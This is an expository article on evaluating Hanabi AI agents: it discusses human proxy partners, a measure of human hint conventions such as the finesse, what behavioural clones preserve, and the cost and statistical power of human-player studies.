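Luck is an unlikely explanation. Chirra and colleagues averaged four trained versions of the agent, and their standard error of 0.16 implies that the scores of individual versions have a standard deviation of about 0.3. The version used in the 2025 test would have had to be more than 1 point better than average. The sampling error from 1,000 games is also only about 0.2.

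If the proxies now always take their most probable action instead of picking at random, that could explain their higher self-play score, since Forkel and colleagues found that this change often raises a policy's score. It is less clear why the change would hurt off-belief learning. A proxy that always takes its first choice may keep misreading an unfamiliar hint in the same way, where picking at random would sometimes lead it to the right reading. Pairing one agent with the same proxies under both rules would settle this, but nobody has published that test.

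Until then, scores from the two papers are not directly comparable. In Chirra and colleagues' test, where both agents played with the proxies under the same conditions, the Astra hybrid leads off-belief learning by 2.05 points. The lead appears to be 0.71 points if the hybrid's score is compared with off-belief learning's score on the 2025 leaderboard.

Chirra and colleagues also did not use the public procedure. They tested 112 two-player policies with each of two proxies, playing at least 1,024 games per pairing. That is at least 229,000 games in total, far more than one evaluation key allows. Jakob Foerster is an author of both papers, so the group presumably had more direct access to the proxies. There is no sign that they tuned the hybrid to the proxies, but the single-run rule, which would have prevented such tuning, did not apply.

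### What a second proxy family would add

The two AH2AC2 proxies for each game size are so alike that averaging over them does little to protect against a fault they share. The Will-Hanabi bot is a more useful addition because it was built in a completely different way, and testing with it revealed a weakness in off-belief learning that testing with the proxies had not.

A cautious way to combine the two scores is to judge each agent by the lower one. Off-belief learning at level 4 then gets 5.19, Fable without the conventions 14.87, Fable with them 18.17 and the Astra hybrid 21.75. This favours agents that do not depend on one partner's habits. It is too harsh if the bot fails with unfamiliar partners in ways a person never would, since a person who sees a partner ignore the conventions can stop relying on them.

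None of the agents Chirra and colleagues tested had trained with a clone of human games, which is another gap. Such agents are the most likely to benefit from resemblance to the proxies, so testing the 2025 best responses with the bot would be especially informative. If their scores collapsed as those of off-belief learning did, their high scores with the proxies would be much weaker evidence of good teamwork.

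Comparing artificial partners with each other cannot show which is closer to people. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that researchers rarely check whether rankings from artificial partners hold with human partners, and describes a plan to check this in a different game with 100 participants and four kinds of agent.

In Hanabi, a much smaller study could already test whether the proxies or the bot better predicts how two agents compare when they play with H-group players. Level 4 off-belief learning scores 1.5 points more than Fable with the conventions when the partners are proxies, and 15 points less when the partner is the bot. If H-group players played 20 games with each agent and scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between the agents would have a standard error of about 3.2 points, which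 is small enough to distinguish a 1.5-point lead from a 15-point deficit.

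## Which human conventions survive in Hanabi logs and in models cloned from them

The AH2AC2 proxies and the Will-Hanabi bot probably interpret some hints differently, but team scores cannot be used to tell which ones. Two papers from Honda's research institutes measure conventions more directly, using the cards that people choose to play. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) compares how often plays fail with how often they would fail if hints had only their literal meaning. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) uses this comparison to find where human conventions differ from those of off-belief learning agents, and whether a clone of human play keeps the human conventions.

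### The convention gap

The literal failure probability of a play is the chance that the card does not fit its stack, given only the visible cards and the literal content of the hints. Suppose hints have narrowed a card down to red or blue and to a rank between 2 and 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack has reached 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 would fit. Among the cards the player cannot see, eight copies match the hints, and three of those would fit. The literal failure probability is 5/8, or 62.5%. If players made eight plays like this and only one failed, the actual failure rate would be 12.5%, and the convention gap, which is the difference between the two, would be 50 percentage points.

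For $N$ plays, the gap is

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat p_i-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i,$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the literal failure probability of play $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the play failed and 0 if it succeeded. The calculation covers the whole hand at once, because a hint about one card can rule out possibilities for another.

Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap tends to zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the players act only on the game record, and the partner's choices reveal nothing about the hidden cards beyond their literal content. In simulations that met all three conditions, the gap was −0.01 percentage points over about two million plays. A gap clearly above zero is therefore good evidence that partners' choices conveyed more than their literal content, unless players also used chat or timing, which is impossible to rule out from the logs. It does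 not prove that they shared a convention, because a partner who simply prefers to hint playable cards also produces a positive gap. A gap of zero is ambiguous too, since a player who takes no risks has a gap of zero with any partner.

In 425 two-player games on hanab.live, people played cards with an average literal failure probability of 31.4%, but only 5.3% of the plays failed. The gap was 26.16 percentage points (95% interval 24.05 to 28.28). Off-belief learning agents playing with copies of themselves had a gap of 1.57 percentage points at level 1, where training teaches them to read past actions literally. The gap rose with each level and reached 21.68 at level 5, the highest tested. A larger gap does not mean better play, since people averaged 18.52 points per game and level 5 agents averaged 24.16.

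| Card played | People: share of plays | People: gap | Level 5: share of plays | Level 5: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after a colour hint about it | 29.0% | +40.9 | 40.4% | +40.3 |
| Straight after a rank hint about it | 24.5% | +20.1 | 24.3% | +11.9 |
| Hinted earlier | 41.1% | +16.8 | 33.7% | +6.4 |
| Unhinted, newest card | 2.9% | +48.8 | 0.8% | +23.5 |
| Unhinted, older card | 2.5% | +43.2 | 0.7% | +18.3 |

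The first row is a convention that people and agents share. A colour hint doesn't reveal the card's rank, so playing the card at once is risky if the hint is taken literally. Level 5's plays of this kind had a literal failure probability of 41.1%, but only 0.8% failed. The agents had evidently learned to treat a colour hint as "play this card" without having seen a human game. Since training without human data can produce this convention, a human proxy's special value depends on the conventions that such agents do not find.

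### The finesse

People differ most from the agents when they play a card they have received no hint about. They did this 484 times, and 286 of those plays came straight after a hint about a different card. Fukushima and Puphal connect this pattern to the finesse, in which a player gives a hint about one card to get the partner to play another.

In a two-player game, both cards are in the same hand. Suppose a player knows one of their cards is a 3, and their partner spends a token to tell them it is red. The red stack has only reached 1, so the hint is of little use until someone plays a red 2. The player sees no red 2 in their partner's hand and infers that they hold it themselves. By convention it is in an agreed position, so they play the card in that position even though their partner has never given a hint about it.

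People played an unhinted card straight after a colour hint about another card 193 times. The literal failure probability of these plays averaged 69.6%, which would mean about 134 failures, but only 11 (5.7%) failed. The gap was 63.9 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for level 5 on the same kind of play.

Level 5 also seldom attempts the finesse. After a colour or rank hint about another card, level 5 played an unhinted card 55 times in 1,000 games, while people did so 286 times in 425 games. When an unhinted play followed something other than a hint, such as a discard, the difference between people and level 5 was small enough to be due to chance. This makes it more likely that the finesse, rather than a general willingness to gamble, explains the human result. However, the researchers did not ask players why they chose each card, so some of the 193 plays may have had other reasons.

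Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning may be unable to express a finesse. Each level builds on the one below, so if the lower level never uses a hint about one card to signal another, the higher level is unlikely to learn to interpret hints that way.

The finesse produces the largest difference per play, but it is rare, so it adds only about 1.4 percentage points to the overall human gap. Cards hinted earlier add far more, because they make up 41% of people's plays and people also have a larger gap than level 5 on them. A clone could therefore lose the finesse completely and still have an overall gap close to that of people.

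### Who is in the logs

The hanab.live community teaches a written system of conventions, so Fukushima and colleagues expect its players to use conventions more than most people do. For the same reason, they do not treat the games as a sample of casual play.

The players seem to bring their conventions with them instead of working them out with each partner. The gap was 22.1 percentage points for pairs who played together once and whose members each had at most two games in the sample, compared with 26.6 points for pairs with at least five games together. But the sample covers only nine days, so some of the apparent strangers may have been playing together for years.

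Even within this community, the gap was larger for stronger pairs. It was 29.1 percentage points when both players averaged at least 22 points, and 21.1 when both averaged below 15. The two groups took similar risks by the literal reading (31.6% and 33.1%), but the stronger pairs failed in 2.5% of plays and the weaker pairs in 12.0%. Weaker players seem to attempt the same kinds of plays but misread or mistime more of them. The comparison is partly circular, because the researchers grouped players by their scores in these same games, and failed plays lower the score.

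Some of the players in the logs are bots. Fukushima and colleagues began with the 1,500 most recent two-player games on the site in February 2026, and 1,055 of these were complete and usable. A known bot had played in 457 of them. They also flagged 29 more accounts that probably belonged to bots or played almost only with them. Some pairs of these accounts, for example, had identical timing patterns. Keeping the flagged accounts' plays would have raised the gap from 26.2 to 27.5 percentage points. A clone fitted to unscreened logs may therefore learn partly from programs that follow the written conventions more strictly than people do.

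The public AH2AC2 games have no player identifiers, so outside researchers cannot run this check on them, count the players, or fit a model to each player as researchers have done in chess. The 425 games do have identifiers, and their players differ in the relevant habit. All 484 unhinted plays came from 72 of the 155 players, though some of the others appear in too few games to judge.

HanabiData, an older set of logs that does have identifiers, contains 2,040 games from a 2017 study by Eger and colleagues, in which 228 people played with one of three hand-written agents. Two participants made 53% of the human plays, while the median participant played two games, so a clone of the pooled data would mostly imitate two people. The plays are about as concentrated as if seven people had contributed equally. The overall gap doesn't reveal this concentration, since leaving those two participants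 out changes it only from 16.4 to 16.8 percentage points.

HanabiData still provides evidence that people's play depends on their partner. The agent Full chooses hints to prompt particular actions and interprets the person's hints the same way, while the agent Outer gives hints only to convey information. Going by the literal content of the hints, people's plays had a similar chance of failing with both agents, 38.5% with Full and 40.6% with Outer, but they actually failed 14.4% of the time with Full and 34.4% with Outer. For 57 of the 69 people who played with both agents, the gap between literal risk and actual failure rate was larger with Full. People's plays of unhinted cards failed 84.3% of the time, more often than the literal probability of 72.2%. A play that works well between two hanab.live regulars can therefore be worse than a blind guess when the partner's hints do not support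 it.

### Which games are kept

The games in the AH2AC2 data are also unusually successful. According to Dizdarević and colleagues, none of the 1,858 public two-player games scored below 13, and the average was 23.37. In Fukushima and Puphal's sample of 425 games, the average was 18.52, but it rose to 23.45 when they left out 106 games that ended early because no more points were possible. The proxies' full training data also contain no zero scores.

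A minimum score of 13 would remove 87 of the 425 games, about one in five. The other 338 could average at most 23.3 points, even if every removed game had scored zero. The minimum alone could explain almost all of the difference in average score.

The kinds of plays differ as well:

| Share of all plays | Broader sample | Public AH2AC2 games |
|---|---|---|
| Unhinted cards | 5.4% | 1.7% |
| Cards played after a colour hint about another card | 2.64% | 1.08% |
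| Cards played after a rank hint about another card | 1.33% | 0.81% |

The share of plays in which people played an unhinted card straight after a hint about another card fell even more steeply, from about 3.2% to about 0.5%. This group includes the finesse. Such plays are risky when the players misunderstand each other, so removing failed games also removes many finesse attempts, including unsuccessful ones that a clone could have used to learn how people get the finesse wrong.

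The overall gap rose instead, to 27.62 percentage points in the public AH2AC2 games. Removing the worst games left fewer failed plays, which widened the gap. A researcher who looked only at this figure might conclude that the selected games are richer in conventions, even though the most distinctive one is much rarer.

Selection by score may not explain the whole decline. If the 338 higher-scoring games had the AH2AC2 rate of 1.7%, they would contain at most 153 unhinted plays. The 87 low-scoring games would then have to contain at least 331, or almost four each. That is possible if those teams were guessing badly, but the AH2AC2 games are also older and may come from a different mix of players. Counting the unhinted plays in the 338 higher-scoring games would show how much of the decline comes from the score limit.

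There is also good evidence that the selected games preserve how the conventions work. Fukushima and Puphal divided the plays into detailed categories and calculated the gap in each. The gaps in the two samples correlated at 0.97, even though the samples share no games. The match was especially close when people played a card of known colour after a colour hint about another card, with a gap of 50.5 percentage points in the broader sample and 50.4 in the public AH2AC2 games.

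Part of that correlation may come from the measure itself, because the gap in a category cannot exceed its average literal failure probability, which tends to be similar in both samples. But people and level 5 had a correlation of only 0.70 on such categories, so 0.97 is still high. The correlation compares the size of the gap in each category and does not account for how often players enter it. That frequency matters a great deal for a clone, which needs enough examples of a play to learn when people make it.

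### What a small clone loses

Fukushima and Puphal tested what cloning preserves by training new clones, not by testing the AH2AC2 proxies. Their human clone learned from 1,700 of the public two-player games by behavioural cloning alone. As a control, they trained an identical network on the same number of level 5 self-play games. Before training, they recorded their predictions, including that the human clone would keep the response to colour hints and lose the rarer conventions.

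Neither clone could play properly with a copy of itself. The human clone scored zero in every game, and the control did so in 97.2% of games. The researchers therefore paired each clone with the original level 5 agent for 500 games and measured the gap only on the clone's plays.

The human clone had learned the common response to colour hints. When it played its newest card straight after a colour hint about that card, the gap was 59.9 percentage points, compared with 56.8 for level 5 itself. The rarer situations, some of which overlap, came out very differently:

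| Situation | Share of plays in the public games | People's gap in those games | Human clone's gap with level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a colour hint about another card | 1.08% | +48.9 | −5.7 |
| After a rank hint about another card | 0.81% | +39.9 | −8.1 |
| Unhinted, newest card | 1.1% | +37.2 | −32.0 |
| Unhinted, older card | 0.7% | +35.3 | −17.6 |

In the first two rows, the clone's plays succeeded about as often as one would expect from the literal content of the hints, within the margin of error. Its plays of unhinted newest cards did much worse, failing 95.5% of the time. Fukushima and Puphal conclude that the clone copies the act of playing an unhinted card without recognising when people do it.

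The choice of partner makes this conclusion less certain. Level 5 gives colour hints that mean "play this card", so the clone kept a convention that its partner also used. But level 5 almost never uses the finesse, so even a perfect copy of a hanab.live player could mistake some of its hints for finesses and then make unhinted plays that fail. The human players in HanabiData also had a negative gap on unhinted cards, so such a gap can occur without cloning.

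The researchers reply that the partner cannot be the whole explanation, because the control clone had a gap of +2.6 percentage points on unhinted newest cards with the same partner. But the control was trained on games between copies of that partner, level 5, so its training data already included level 5's way of giving hints. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the human clone failed to learn the convention or learned it but could not use it with level 5.

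### Whether the AH2AC2 proxies lost the finesse

The proxies had far more training data than the small clone. In the public games, an unhinted play comes straight after a hint about another card 0.13 times per game. At that rate, the small clone was trained on about 220 examples, while the two-player proxies' 99,380 training games would contain about 13,000. Fukushima and Puphal also found that the correlation between the control's gaps and those of level 5 rose with more data, from 0.842 with 1,858 games to 0.916 with 5,000 and 0.967 with 20,000. They accept that the rare human conventions may survive in a clone trained on 100,000 games.

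The checks Dizdarević's group ran on its proxies would probably not reveal the loss. A two-player game has about 65 moves, so getting every one of these plays wrong would lower a proxy's accuracy at predicting the recorded moves by only 0.2 percentage points. The proxies' average information per play would hardly change either.

A good self-play score is weak evidence that a proxy has learned a convention, because players can often make up for a missing one. Fukushima and Puphal blocked level 5 from playing cards in the category that contributed most to its gap. This lowered the score by 0.39 points per game, compared with 0.27 when they blocked random plays equally often. The agents often played the blocked card later. Blocking the eight largest categories together lowered the score by 1.84 points, more than twice the 0.77-point total from blocking each one separately. These experiments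 involved the agents' own conventions, and level 5 uses the finesse too rarely for the same test to measure its effect. But they suggest that two copies of a proxy could both lack the finesse and still score well together.

Losing the finesse would matter more when the proxies are used to rank other agents. Off-belief learning agents rarely use the finesse, so a proxy that had also lost it would make these agents look more compatible with hanab.live players than they are. This could help explain why the level 4 agent did so much better with the proxies than with the Will-Hanabi bot, though the bot differs from the proxies in many other ways.

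The challenge's organisers could settle the question with the games they have kept private. They could select positions where a person had just received a finesse hint and then played the right unhinted card, and measure the probability the proxies assign to that play. This test would avoid the main weakness of the experiment with level 5, because the partner in every such position is a real player who meant the hint as a finesse.

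## What tests with human Hanabi players measure, and what they cost

Even a proxy that had kept every H-group convention would produce only moves and scores. People also form an opinion of the agent they play with, and in Hanabi that opinion can conflict with the score.

### Similar scores and a clear preference

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues paired 29 adults with two agents. One was SmartBot, the hand-written program designed to play with copies of itself. The other was an Other-Play agent, which they picked because Other-Play had the best published cross-play scores at the time. They expected people to score higher with the Other-Play agent and like it more.

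Each participant played a practice game, then three games with one agent and three with the other. Participants did not know which agent was which, and the researchers balanced the order across the group. After every game, participants rated 12 statements on a seven-point scale, covering topics such as trust and whether they understood the agent's intentions. At the end, they answered eight questions comparing the two agents.

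The two agents' scores did not differ significantly ($p=.71$), but people favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight questions, including those about trust and which agent played Hanabi better. Opinions were divided only on mental workload.

Some participants preferred SmartBot even though they scored much higher with Other-Play. One scored 70 of a possible 75 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, but still gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. Another, whose hints Other-Play kept ignoring, complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." Several found the games with Other-Play undemanding because they had given up on working with it, so a low workload rating does not always mean that an agent is easy to work with.

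The similar scores are weak evidence that the two agents were equally good. For ten of the 29 people, the three-game totals with the two agents differed by at least 17 points. If these differences were roughly normal and centred on zero, their standard deviation was about 18 points, or 6 points per game. The average difference across the 29 people then has a standard error of about 1.1 points per game, so a true lead of 2 points per game for either agent would fit the data.

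### Predicting preference without people

The same group later looked for measurements that could predict people's preferences before anyone played with an agent. For *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), Siu and colleagues had a large collection of Hanabi agents play 125 games in each pairing. They then recruited 241 people to play with eight of these agents, including RandomBot, which picks legal moves at random. Each person played four games with one randomly chosen agent and four with another, and the researchers dropped the first game with each as practice.

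The researchers summed each person's answers to six statements about teamwork, trust and predictability into a teamwork rating from 0 to 35. The table gives the rating's correlation with each measure. Instantaneous coordination is how much one player's action reveals about the partner's next action. Variety is high when an agent spreads its choices evenly over the possible actions. Context independence is high when an action tends to occur with one feature of the game, whatever else is happening.

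| Measure | All agents | Without RandomBot |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the person giving the rating | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Self-play score | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Cross-play score, same training method | – | 0.23 |
| Cross-play score, other methods | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Instantaneous coordination | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Variety of actions | −0.09 | 0.30 |
| Variety of action and response pairs | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Context independence | −0.03 | −0.22 |
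| Discarding a card known to be playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| Playing a card known to be unplayable | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Playing a card known to be playable | 0.42 | 0.17 |

The second column of figures is more useful, because people disliked playing with the random player and many measures separate it from all the others. Final score, with a correlation of 0.20, accounts for only about 4% of the variation in ratings. The best predictor, instantaneous coordination, accounts for about 11%, and the researchers fitted it with a curve on which ratings peak at a moderate value.

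Siu and colleagues conclude that an agent's average score with other AI agents predicts its ratings better than its average score with people does. Their calculation does not quite support this, because they averaged the scores between agents over many games, which removes almost all the luck, but used each participant's own scores for play with people. Those scores depend heavily on the deal and on the participant's skill. A fair comparison would also average each agent's scores over all its human partners.

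The effects of the other predictors are hard to separate from those of the training method. Of the seven agents besides RandomBot, three were trained with off-belief learning, and people gave these some of the highest ratings. All three also had more varied actions and responses, lower context independence and lower instantaneous coordination than any of the other four. Although the study has 482 ratings, it has only these seven agents to compare, so it cannot show whether people liked the varied play or something else that off-belief learning produces.

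Participants could press a button whenever a partner's move looked questionable, which gives more direct evidence on obvious mistakes. Of the presses that followed a played card, 43% came after the agent played a card it had enough information to know was unplayable. Of the presses that followed a discard, 13% came after the agent discarded a card it could have known was playable. When agents played among themselves, each of these mistakes made up about 1% of moves or less for every agent except RandomBot. Most presses had some other cause, so an agent could avoid every provable mistake and still make moves its partner finds questionable.

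### What a fixed proxy leaves out

To measure trust or workload, researchers need people to fill in questionnaires. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) introduces two questionnaires, one on how cooperative a partner seems and one on how far the pair feels like a team. In its Hanabi study, 94 students each played two games with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with an agent trained by playing with the rule-based one. Both questionnaires distinguished better partners from worse ones. In Overcooked, Li and colleagues found that people rated TALENTS higher for trust and fluency than an agent trained as a best response to a population.

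These opinions matter even to a researcher who cares only about the score, because a person who no longer trusts an agent may stop acting on its hints. Siu and colleagues suspect that agents trained on human games fail to capture this loss of trust and the changes in effort or strategy that follow. The same should apply to human proxies, because even a proxy with memory starts each game afresh, however badly the agent played in the previous one.

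A fixed proxy also doesn't learn from one game to the next. In the 2021 study, scores rose significantly from the first set of three games to the second ($p=.009$). Some of that gain probably came from players getting used to the interface or to Hanabi. But an agent that is confusing at first and easy to work with after five games may be worth having, and tests with a fixed proxy would not show that improvement because the agent's average score would stay the same from game to game.

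People may also play differently when they know their partner is a machine. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, describes a "machine penalty", a tendency to cooperate less with a partner identified as artificial. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) found the opposite in a repeated prisoner's dilemma when players could exchange messages throughout. They cooperated about 8 percentage points more with an AI than with a person. Neither result applies directly to Hanabi, because its players can't gain by betraying each other as they can in the prisoner's dilemma.

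A team game on the Nintendo Switch is a closer match. In *Super Mario Meets AI*, Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025) had teams collect ingredients for a recipe, then replaced a member of some teams with an AI that outperforms most people. According to Harvard Business Review's *When AI Teammates Come On Board, Performance Drops* (2024), which describes 110 two-person teams, those with an AI replacement gathered an average of three fewer ingredients over the next six rounds than those that stayed together. Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance* adds that the remaining people became less productive, although highly skilled teams did not suffer. Part of the decline may come from losing a familiar partner, whether the replacement is a person or an AI.

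Hiding the partner's identity removes this influence, but it also makes the test less like real use, where the influence would be present. After the games but before the questionnaires, Attig and colleagues told their students what they had played with. The label therefore didn't affect the students' play, but their ratings may reflect both their experience of the games and their attitude to machines.

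### Who takes part, and in what order

Results depend on which players a study recruits. In the 2021 study, 19 of the 29 participants rated their Hanabi experience above 5 on a seven-point scale. They rated Other-Play much lower than the ten less experienced players did, while both groups rated SmartBot about the same. A sample with more beginners would probably have shown a weaker preference for SmartBot.

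Only 93 of the 241 participants in the 2025 study rated their familiarity with Hanabi at 4 or above, and participants rated SmartBot and Other-Play similarly. Siu and colleagues write that this largely supports their earlier finding, but in 2021 participants clearly favoured SmartBot, even though the two agents' scores were similar. The mix of skill levels is a plausible reason for the change, but there are others. For example, the first study ran over video calls and the second through a website. Neither design can isolate the cause.

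Balancing the order in which people play with the agents spreads practice evenly between them but does not prevent carry-over. For example, a person might learn from SmartBot what a hint means and then misread the same hint from Other-Play. Attig and colleagues could only partly balance the order because they put both artificial agents in the same session. In the 2025 study, the researchers added some agents late, so fewer people played with them, and those people came from a later round of recruitment.

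Hu and colleagues used only two shuffles of the deck in their 2020 test with a board game club. Reusing a shuffle removes the luck of the deal from a comparison between agents, but the result may hold only for those deals. Siu and colleagues let the decks vary in 2021 and accepted the extra noise.

If people can play as often as they like, a few enthusiasts can dominate the results, as two participants did in HanabiData. Fukushima and colleagues found that the result of one of their comparisons between partners in those logs depended on whether they weighted every play or every person equally.

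### The price of one comparison

Payments to players are modest. The 2021 participants each received 10 dollars for a session of 1.5 to 2.5 hours, or roughly 5 dollars an hour, which many ethics boards would now question. With a prize and one repeated session, the total was 350 dollars, about 2 dollars for each of the 174 games. A member of staff also had to supervise about 58 hours of play, assuming two hours per session.

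The 2025 study paid each participant $5 plus $1 for each point of their average score, for 30 to 90 minutes of play. Assuming an average of 12 points, this comes to $17 per person and about $4,100 for all 241. Experts can cost much more. At 60 cents a point, the 224 repeated games in the 2022 study cost about $2,900, or $13 a game.

The number of people required depends mainly on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. If each person plays three counted games with both agents, and the per-game difference has a standard deviation $\sigma_d$ across people, a test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ with about

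$$n=\left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma_d}{\delta}\right)^2$$

people. The table uses the rough value of 6 points for $\sigma_d$ from the 2021 study, and the 2025 rate of 17 dollars for a session of about an hour.

| True difference per game | People | Payments (US dollars) | Hours of play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 32 | 540 | 32 |
| 2 points | 71 | 1,200 | 71 |
| 1 point | 283 | 4,800 | 283 |

These figures leave out staff time, software, recruitment fees and ethics review. When a test has to detect a difference of 2 or 3 points, finding enough suitable players is likely to be harder than paying them. There may not be 283 H-group players willing to take part even once, and there certainly won't be that many every time someone changes an agent.

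### Bias against noise

Whether many proxy games or a few human ones give the better answer depends on the size of the proxy's bias. If a test has a bias of $b$ points and its scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the expected squared error after $n$ independent games is

$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent's scores with the proxy have a standard deviation of 5 points and average 2 points too high. After 1,000 games the expected squared error is $4+0.025$, which is a typical error of 2.0 points. Even a million games would barely reduce it. The agent's scores with people have a standard deviation of 8 points and no bias. After 40 games with 40 different people, the expected squared error is $64/40=1.6$, a typical error of 1.3 points. Sixteen games with different people would be about as accurate as the 1,000 proxy games.

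If the proxy's bias were only 1 point, its typical error would be 1.0 and it would be the better choice. The two tests are equally accurate when the bias is about 1.25 points.

When researchers compare two agents and the proxy overrates agent $A$ by $b_A$ and agent $B$ by $b_B$, the squared error of the measured difference is

$$(b_A-b_B)^2+\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{n},$$

with $n$ games per agent. A bias that the two agents share cancels, however large it is. In the table, the proxy plays 1,000 games with each agent, and people play 40 with each.

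| What the researchers want to know | Proxy's bias | Typical error with the proxy | Typical error with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent's score | +1 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| One agent's score | +2 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| The difference between two agents | +2 for both | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| The difference between two agents | +2 and −1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

The proxy is far better in the third row and far worse in the fourth, and you can't tell from its scores which row applies. Two versions of one agent probably share most of their bias, but an agent trained with a clone and one trained without human data probably don't.

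The human figures are calculated as if every game came from a different person. If four people played ten games each, and 25 of the 64 units of variance came from differences between people, the squared error for one agent would be $25/4+39/40\approx7.2$. The typical error would be 2.7 points, which is larger than the biased proxy's.

Human tests can also cancel out differences in player skill. If the same 40 people each play one game with each agent, and skill raises scores equally with either, it doesn't affect the difference between the agents' scores. This reduces the typical error in that difference from 1.8 points to 1.4.

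### Screening with proxies and confirming with people

Researchers can combine the two methods by trying many agents with a proxy and testing the best few with people. If 32 people play with each agent and each session covers two agents, testing 20 agents would take 320 sessions and about 5,400 dollars in payments, while testing four would take 64 sessions and about 1,100 dollars. One of the four should be an agent that did badly with the proxy, because if people do well with it, the proxy is not a reliable way to screen agents.

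In the 2025 study, a screen that kept only the two agents with the highest average scores in play with agents from other methods would have rejected the agents people worked with best. Those two were Other-Play (16.4) and Any-Play (16.1), a related method that encourages varied behaviour in training. The three off-belief learning agents averaged between 12.5 and 14.8, but with people they scored higher and received better ratings than the other two.

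That screen used artificial partners, several of them trained by methods closely related to Other-Play. The AH2AC2 proxies would have been a better screen, since level 4 off-belief learning beat Other-Play by about seven points with them. This is a rare case where the same methods were tested with both Hanabi proxies and people, and the results agree. But it covers only one pair of methods, with a large difference between them, and the two studies may have used different trained versions.

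Researchers can also use human games to estimate the proxy's bias. If games with people show that the proxy overrates three agents by 1.8, 2.1 and 2.3 points, researchers can reasonably subtract about 2 points from a similar fourth agent's proxy score. If the three errors were +5, 0 and −3, no single correction would work, and researchers should not use the proxy to rank agents that differ as those three do.

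In the final human test, it helps if every participant plays with every remaining agent. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), each participant played with three unnamed agents, and the researchers compared each participant's scores and preferences across the agents instead of comparing averages for separate groups.

### A planned test of cross-play rankings

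Testing only the winner of a screen with people does not show how all the agents would have ranked with people, so it does not test the screen. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, from October 2026, describes a study meant to find out the full ranking in a game where two players land a spacecraft together, one controlling the main engine and the other the side thrusters.

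The researchers trained one of their agents with artificial partners that have some human limits. These partners see the game 80 to 110 milliseconds late, take about another 70 milliseconds to press a key, pause before their next input and miss small changes in speed and tilt. The researchers took these limits from published research on perception and reaction times rather than from game logs, so the partners are not human proxies.

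In a pilot, 20 people played the game alone. The constrained partners, also playing alone, resembled these people more closely than unconstrained agents did on 15 of 22 measures. But the constrained partners varied much less than the people did. The average length of a main-engine press had a standard deviation of 171 milliseconds across people and 49 milliseconds across the constrained partners.

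The researchers compared their agent with three others, which were produced by population-based training, Fictitious Co-Play and ordinary joint training. When paired with unfamiliar artificial partners of all four kinds, their agent averaged 250.8, the population-based agent 251.7, the Fictitious Co-Play agent 244.4 and the jointly trained agent 227.7.

Each of the 100 participants will play 20 rounds with every kind of agent, in random order, and 20 rounds alone before and after. A round lasts about ten seconds, so a session involves about 20 minutes of play. Each kind of agent will have ten separately trained versions, and ten people will play with each, so that one lucky training run is not mistaken for a better method. As of early December 2026, the researchers do not appear to have published results.

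The first three averages are so close that cross-play supports only one firm prediction, that joint training will come last with people. If all four methods were equally good with people, joint training would still come last by chance one time in four. A large difference among the other three would be more informative, because the cross-play averages would not have predicted it.
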